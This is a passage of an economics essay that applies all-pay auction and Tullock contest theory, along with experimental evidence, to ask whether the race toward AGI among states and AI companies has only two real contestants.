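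People may also enjoy winning for its own sake. If winning is worth an extra 2 points to everyone, valuations of 10, 8 and 6 become 12, 10 and 8. Bidders 1 and 2 then bid more, but bidder 3 still stays out because the order hasn't changed. Joy of winning brings bidder 3 in only if people differ in how much they enjoy it. When the prize is worth 16 to bidder 2 and 15 to bidder 3, bidder 3 becomes the second-strongest bidder if he or she enjoys winning slightly more than bidder 2 does. This could explain why bidders 2 and 3 entered almost equally often. Bidder 2 also bid more than the prize was worth in 17% of its positive bids, which suggests that some subjects wanted more than the money.

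Risk aversion does not make bidder 3 bid either, as long as all bidders are equally risk-averse. Bidder 3 needs a better chance of winning than bidder 2 does to be willing to risk 4 points, because it has less to win. The same is true if all bidders feel losses more strongly than gains.

The third bidder may enter, though, if bidders weigh losses differently. Suppose the valuations are 100, 8 and 6, and only bidder 2 counts each point lost as two. To keep bidder 2 indifferent, bidder 1 must bid low more often, so a bid of 2 now beats bidder 1 40% of the time instead of 25%. Bidder 2 usually stays out because bidder 1 is so strong. Bidder 3 would therefore enter, since a bid of 2 would win about 38% of the time and earn an expected profit of about 0.26.

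Fehr and Schmid measured risk attitudes by asking subjects to choose between a coin toss for 4 euros and various certain amounts. As the strongest bidder, risk-averse subjects played safe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Loss aversion cannot explain why safe bids were more common when bidder 1's valuation was 51 instead of 30, since a losing bid costs the same in both cases. Regret can explain it, because a bidder who loses after a low bid has given up a certain profit of 35 points when the valuation is 51, but only 14 when it is 30. In *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents*, Hyndman, Ozbay and Sujarittanonta also consider regret as an explanation for overbidding, along with risk aversion and logit errors.

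Regret explains bidder 1's behavior better than bidder 3's, because bidder 3 has no certain profit to give up. Limited reasoning also explains bidder 1 better. If bidder 1 believes that its rivals bid at random up to their valuations, its best reply is to bid just enough to be sure of winning, but a bidder 3 who reasons even one step ahead never bids. Noise and differences in how much people care about winning are therefore more plausible explanations for bidder 3's entry, though the experiments do not distinguish between them.

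### Language models as bidders

Some economists now use language models as experimental subjects. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, found fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games, but none on all-pay auctions or Tullock contests. Teo argues that a model can retrieve the solution to a well-known game from its training text, while people have to work it out with limited attention. If so, a model that recognises the game should stay out when it is in bidder 3's position.

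Results from ordinary auctions, where losers pay nothing, give this some support. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost exactly as theory predicts when each bidder had its own private valuation. In second-price auctions, where people tend to bid too much, three of the other four mostly bid too little. In *Not Yet* (2026), however, people outperformed language models in a Colonel Blotto tournament, in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields.

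### A cleaner test

A direct test would keep the first two valuations at 10 and 8 and vary only the third, using, for example, 4, 6, 7.9 and 8.1. Theory predicts that bidder 3 never bids at the first three values and bids 81% of the time at 8.1, when it has the second-highest valuation. If choices are noisy, bidder 3 should instead bid gradually more often as its valuation rises. Subjects would keep the same role for many rounds to show whether bidder 3 learns to stay out. In some sessions, a computer would play the two stronger bidders' equilibrium strategies, which would show whether bidder 3 enters because of its own errors or because human opponents bid differently.

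The experimenter could then run the same valuations as a lottery. With a valuation of 6, bidder 3 should spend 0.76 in the lottery and nothing in the all-pay auction, while with a valuation of 4 it should stay out of both. A few auctions for a prize worth nothing would show how much each subject will pay just to win. If the subjects who pay most also tend to enter as bidder 3, joy of winning is probably why they enter. Larger stakes would help too, since people have little reason to stop making a mistake that costs them 8 cents.

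## Whether the AI race has only two real contestants

In 2020, the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri used contest theory to study the race for AGI and concluded that only the most competitive teams would take part. Their conclusion comes from a theorem in which normally just one team invests, not from the two-bidder result, although they called their model an all-pay contest.

With two teams, team 1 invents AGI with probability

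a1·x1/(b1 + x1 + x2),

where x1 and x2 are the two investments. The formula for team 2 has the same form. The number a1 is the highest probability team 1 could ever reach, and b1 reflects how hard it finds the research. Luck matters as much as in a Tullock contest with r = 1, but here it is also possible that nobody succeeds. The prize is worth 1, and team 1 pays c1 per unit of investment.

Each team maximises its chance of winning, subject to not losing money on average, rather than maximising profit. A team breaks even when total investment equals a/c − b, so each team keeps investing until the total reaches its own limit. The team with the highest limit is still willing to invest when the others have reached theirs, which drives them out.

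Suppose a is 0.8 for team 1 and 0.7 for team 2, while c is 0.5 and b is 0.1 for both. The limits are then 1.5 and 1.3. If team 2 invested 0.5, team 1 would invest 1.0 to bring the total to 1.5. Team 2 would win 22% of the time but pay 0.25, so it would have to cut back. Team 1 would then invest more to bring the total back to 1.5, and this would continue until team 1 invested 1.5 and team 2 nothing. Team 1 then succeeds 75% of the time and breaks even.

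If team 1 maximises profit instead, it stops investing once another unit would reduce its profit, which leaves room for team 2 to invest too. Team 1 invests about 0.18 and team 2 about 1.13. Team 2, the weaker team, succeeds 56% of the time, and team 1 succeeds 10%. If both maximise profit, they invest about 0.40 and 0.34. A third team with the same costs would then join if its value of a were above about 0.42.

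So team 1's objective keeps team 2 out. In the all-pay auction, bidder 2 takes part because bidder 1 would cut its bid to a penny if it had no opponent. A team that cares only about its chance of winning doesn't cut back when it is alone, so a rival never gets an easy chance to beat it.

Naudé and Dimitri also argued that the difficulty of AGI would keep the number of teams small, and they guessed that about half a dozen could seriously compete. Their theorem doesn't support that number, because it implies that at most one team invests when the limits differ, however hard the research is. When several teams tie for the highest limit, they can divide the investment among themselves in any way. A second prize for partial success makes the leading team invest more, but still no other team invests.

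Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, take the number of teams as given. Each team chooses how many safety precautions to give up to finish sooner. If everyone's abilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its precautions depend only on its lead over the second-strongest. The number of teams still matters, because the top two are usually closer in ability when there are more teams. Suppose each team's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, dropping all precautions is worth 1 unit of ability, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

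### The United States and China

The case for a two-player race is strongest when the contestants are states. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two separate races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also treats the United States and China as the two primary actors. Ferguson and Root both assume there are two states in the race rather than deriving the number.

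The United States and China are far ahead of every other country. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, which came third. Ferguson considers France's Mistral the only real European AI company, and notes that its best model ranked 114th on one leaderboard in mid-2026.

With a gap this wide, two states could be the only serious contestants even if luck played a large part. If national strengths were proportional to those counts, a third state would need a strength above 18.75 to take part in a Tullock contest with r = 1, and South Korea's would be 5. This is only an illustration, because the counts measure what countries produced, not what winning is worth to them. A country may have produced few models because it decided not to compete.

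Mutual fear could also reduce the race to two contestants. In Klose and Kovenock's political example, the two parties that most wanted to stop each other drove out a third that valued its own victory just as highly. If Washington and Beijing each fear the other's success more than anyone else's, a rich third state might stay out for the same reason. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has measured these preferences.

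Still, neither superpower bids as a single contestant. In the United States, private companies decide most of the spending, and Ferguson says the federal government deliberately chose not to regulate them. Smaller countries also spend money on AI, although the theorem predicts they would spend nothing. Perhaps they want models in their own languages, or don't want to depend on foreign suppliers.

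States can also hold each other back, which bidders in an all-pay auction cannot do. In Root's simplest game, both sides sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. The two-bidder result doesn't cover contests with sabotage, so for states the wide gap is a better reason than the theorem to concentrate on two players.

### Two companies, or five

The two-player reading is harder to defend for companies. Ferguson estimates that around five companies are in the race, perhaps only two, and at most a dozen.

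A defender of the two-player reading can fairly exclude most of the developers on Stanford's list, since a university laboratory with one notable model isn't trying to overtake Anthropic. Training a leading model is expensive, and a company that expects to come third might do better to save its money. If so, two companies should be spending heavily and the rest very little.

The spending figures don't look like that. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, five companies expected to make up to $828 billion of capital investments in 2026:

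| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 | Share of Amazon's |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 100% |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion | 93% |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 77% |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 66% |
| SpaceX (includes xAI) | up to $88 billion | 40% |

These totals cover whole companies, so they include things like Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. But the totals do not drop sharply after second place.

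The number of contestants would matter to any agreement to slow down, since a deal between two companies might be enough if only those two were active. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes three laboratories. In Gan's scenario, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research would stretch this to 69 months. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan also finds that each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories rises, provided the danger at a given pace doesn't depend on that number. In the all-pay auction with equal bidders, by contrast, each bidder spends less when there are more of them.

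### Who the bidder is

The largest spenders and the leading developers are partly different companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the highest-scoring publicly available model in its comparison as of early December 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears in the table of capital spending, and both have relied heavily on data centres that other companies own. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

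Some of Amazon's and Microsoft's spending may therefore support other companies' bids, and counting both the owner of a data centre and the developer that rents it would count one contestant twice. Even without double counting, there are more than two contestants. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX each pay for their own data centres and train their own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic bring the number of American developers to five.

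Gan reports that the same five and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In China, Moonshot had one of the highest-scoring models in late 2026, and Alibaba had the third-highest number of notable models on Stanford's list for 2025.

The United States has several companies spending at once, so it isn't behaving like a group in the model of group contests described earlier, where each country would put forward only its strongest company.

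### What a loser keeps

A company that loses the race to AGI still owns its data centres and may be able to rent them out. Whether this draws a third contestant into the race depends on when the company recovers its money.

The two-bidder result still holds if a company recovers money only when it loses, as with Siegel's partial refunds. Revenue that arrives whether the company wins or loses lowers the cost of bidding. If a prize is worth 6 to a company that gets back 40% of its spending from customers, each unit it bids costs only 0.6, so it competes as if the prize were worth 10. Against rivals who value the prize at 10 and 8 and recover nothing, it would tie for first place, and the company at 8 would drop out. Revenue of this kind can change which two companies compete, but it doesn't by itself lead a third to compete.

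Some capital spending may not be a bid in the race. Gan points out that chips can't be used for research while they are serving customers. Suppose three companies each spend 5 on computing for customers, who cover the cost, and the race is worth 10, 8 and 6 to them. Their average total spending would be 9, 8.2 and 5. An outsider would see three heavy spenders, although the third company would be spending nothing on the race.

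The accounts don't yet show how much of the spending customers will cover. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that all of the five companies except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so their investments exceeded the cash from their operations. But South (2026), in *3 Cloud Giants Are Pouring Billions Into AI*, notes that cloud companies commit to land, power and chips years before any revenue arrives. We would therefore expect negative cash flow whether the spending is a costly gamble on winning or a sound investment in its early years.

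Even if cloud customers paid for every data centre, developers still couldn't recover other costs, such as researchers' salaries and the computing used for failed experiments. Amazon develops its own models as well as renting out computers, so at least part of its spending is a bid.

### One prize or a market to share

Naudé and Dimitri assume that the first company to build AGI gains a dominant position that nobody else can share. If they are right, an all-pay auction with a single prize is a reasonable description of the race. Today, however, several developers sell their models at once. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download.

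With four equal prizes, the rule for ordered costs would allow five active contestants, the same as the number of American developers. This match means little because the four providers are unlikely to earn equal amounts, and customers often use more than one provider.

A divided market is probably closer to a Tullock contest. A company with 15% of a market has the same expected revenue as one with a 15% chance of winning all of it, so a third company may find it worthwhile to compete for a small share. Fudenberg and Koh use this kind of rule in their main example, where two firms divide a flow of profit according to their technology. Gan uses a related rule that gives a laboratory that arrives late some chance of the prize.

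Companies may also be competing both for current customers and for a much larger future prize. Sales to current customers could keep a third company in business even if it had little hope of reaching AGI first. How much this matters depends on whether the first AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. If rivals could match it within a few months, the larger prize might never exist.

### Whether everyone knows the order

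The two-bidder result depends on a clear gap between second and third place, and in AI second place is hard to assign. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives these scores for late October:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 55 |
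| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |

Anthropic led, and Moonshot, OpenAI, Google and Meta were close together behind it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new Kimi model passed Meta's Muse Wonder on this index. But Muse Wonder was ahead of Kimi on a ranking based on realistic work tasks, which rated Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder at 1857 and Kimi at 1846, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons.

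Test scores don't measure valuations, because two companies can have equally good models even if one spent far more or values winning far more. But if the underlying strengths are as close as the scores, a third company would lose very little by competing, as bidder 3 did in the near tie between valuations of 8 and 7.9. Its directors could hardly detect so small a disadvantage in advance.

Companies also hide some of their progress. Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Uncertainty about rivals' progress gives a nearly equal third company another reason to compete.

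If companies could watch their rivals' progress and leave at any time, the race would resemble a war of attrition, in which surplus contestants tend to leave quickly. The long commitments that South describes make it difficult to leave. A company that has already ordered chips and power for the next several years is closer to a bidder who has submitted a sealed bid. This could help explain why a third company stays in even after falling behind.

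### Whether the biggest spender wins

Amazon expected to spend more than any other company in 2026, but it didn't have the leading model. On December 3, its open-weight model Ergo, which anyone can download and run, scored 323 on the index that Raschka used, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A leading closed model had reached Ergo's score 177 days earlier and Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so Amazon was about three months behind the Chinese start-up that makes Kimi.

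This is weaker evidence of luck than it seems. Most of Amazon's money didn't go into Ergo, so capital spending is a poor measure of its bid. Better researchers may also help a team get more out of each dollar, but the team's valuation already reflects that. To show that luck matters, one would have to find developers who made equally effective efforts and got very different results.

Luck must still play some part, since a developer cannot know beforehand which research ideas will work. Under the Tullock rule with r = 1, a third company whose valuation is close to the second's would compete.

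Economies of scale work in the opposite direction. If a developer needs a very large cluster of chips before it has a real chance, r is above 1, and even a slight rise can drive a third company out. Nobody has estimated r for AI, so the role of luck doesn't settle how many companies should compete.

Limits on spending could also bring in a third company. Ferguson lists several constraints on the race, including the supply of electricity, the number of advanced chip factories and whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of investment over five years. In Che and Gale's auctions, a low enough cap on every bidder's spending lets three bidders spend the same amount and share the chance of winning. But a chip shortage doesn't limit every company to the same spending, because it may only raise the price of chips, and the richest companies can still buy more than the others.

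### Cheap imitation

A follower may need to spend little to match a score that a leader has already reached, but a great deal to exceed it. It would then resemble firm 3 in Siegel's lobbying example, which competes against two stronger rivals.

Open-weight models follow the leaders closely. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly 8 to 10 months on private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune models to public questions, so the shorter gap may overstate how well open models keep up.

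Followers can also fall behind again quickly. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

These comparisons measure time, not cost. They are consistent with followers reaching low scores cheaply, but a company could also stay three months behind by spending almost as much as the leader. Telling which is true would require knowing what Moonshot and similar developers spent.

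Imitation may also make winning less valuable. If followers catch up within three months, the leader can charge high prices only briefly. In Gan's model, laboratories stop racing if they all publish every finding immediately, because none can then get ahead. Real open releases are far from this, since they come later and leave much of the research private. A laboratory can also release a model's weights without explaining how to produce the next model.

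### Who minds losing to whom

Many people in AI care which rival wins. Leading the Future, a political group whose supporters include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, has argued that AI rules would help China gain superiority. In May 2026, President Trump said an order on voluntary safety reviews was delayed because he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Ferguson reports both statements. Opponents of regulation would have reason to use this argument even if they cared little about China, so these statements are imperfect evidence of what companies would pay to prevent a Chinese victory.

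Suppose, though, that two American laboratories would each rather lose to the other than to a Chinese rival. The three would resemble the two allies and the outsider in Klose and Kovenock's example, where either all three compete or one ally relies on the other to compete. Patriotic preferences could therefore lead a third laboratory to compete or give it a reason to stay out.

Ownership also gives some companies a reason to care who wins. Google competes with Anthropic but has invested in it, so it gains something if Anthropic succeeds. In Konrad's model, a stake of the right size can lead a third firm to compete, but applying the model to Google would require knowing how much each company values winning.

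Some company leaders say they would prefer that all the companies compete less. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said a pause would be very hard to enforce. If both meant what they said, they are spending partly because their rivals are, which could be true with any number of contestants.

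### What could explain a third heavy spender

Some premises could fail without leading a third company to spend heavily. For a rough comparison, the table uses the examples from earlier sections to show the third contestant's average spending as a share of the strongest contestant's.

| What departs from the two-bidder result | Example | Third contestant's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | valuations of 10, 8 and 6 | 0% |
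| Cheap low scores | Siegel's three lobbying firms | 10% |
| Mistakes or enjoyment of winning | laboratory, valuations of 30, 16 and 15 | 12% |
| Luck | Tullock contest with r = 1, valuations of 10, 8 and 6 | 30% |
| Private strengths | highest possible valuations of 10, 8 and 6 | 39% |
| Customers pay for some computing | 5 units each, valuations of 10, 8 and 6 | 56% |
| Near tie for second place | three-way pattern, valuations of 10, 8 and 7.9 | 61% |
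| Two equal prizes | valuations of 10, 8, 6 and 4 | 62% |
| Preferences about which rival wins | two allies and an outsider | 64% |

The percentages would change with the valuations, and the near-tie pattern is not quite an equilibrium. Still, based on these percentages, cheap imitation seems a better explanation for a follower that spends modestly than for a company spending $170 billion. It may well account for some open-weight developers. Mistakes are also a doubtful explanation, since laboratory subjects were risking only a few cents, while a company's directors have far more reason to think carefully.

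Microsoft expected to spend 77% as much as Amazon. Among companies that both own their data centres and train leading models, Meta expected to spend 71% as much as Alphabet, and SpaceX 43%. Cloud revenue, room in the market for several sellers, and a near tie for second place could each explain third contestants of roughly this size.

Luck could also keep more than two companies in the race, if they are more evenly matched than in the table. In a Tullock contest with r = 1 where all $828 billion counts as bids, the five companies would choose the amounts they announced if Amazon valued the prize at about $1,128 billion, Alphabet at $1,100 billion, Microsoft at $1,042 billion, Meta at $1,004 billion and SpaceX at $926 billion. The lowest valuation is only 18% below the highest. A sixth company would stay out if it valued the prize at $828 billion or less.

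This calculation shows that moderate differences in strength are compatible with five heavy spenders when luck matters. In the all-pay auction, no set of five different valuations could produce five heavy spenders. The calculation doesn't show that the AI race is a Tullock contest, because it uses five valuations to reproduce five amounts and so could have fitted almost any pattern of spending.

My numbers, in other words, would fit several explanations equally well, and company-wide budgets can't separate them.

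The most useful missing figure is how much each company spends on developing its own models, apart from the computing it builds for customers. If that spending were close to zero for all but two companies, the two-bidder result could still describe the race despite the five large budgets. If a third company were spending heavily on research and could not recover the money by selling computing, cloud revenue would not be enough to explain its spending. The most likely reasons would then be a shared market, luck or a close contest for second place.
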